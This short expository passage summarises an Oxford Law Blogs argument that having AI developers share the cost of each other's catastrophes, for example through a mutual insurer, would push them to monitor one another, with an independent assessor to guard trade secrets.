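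Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that making AI developers share the cost of each other's catastrophes would encourage them to monitor one another. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. If five developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to ask what the others were testing. Because they are also competitors, they would probably need an independent assessor to check each company without passing its secrets to the rest.
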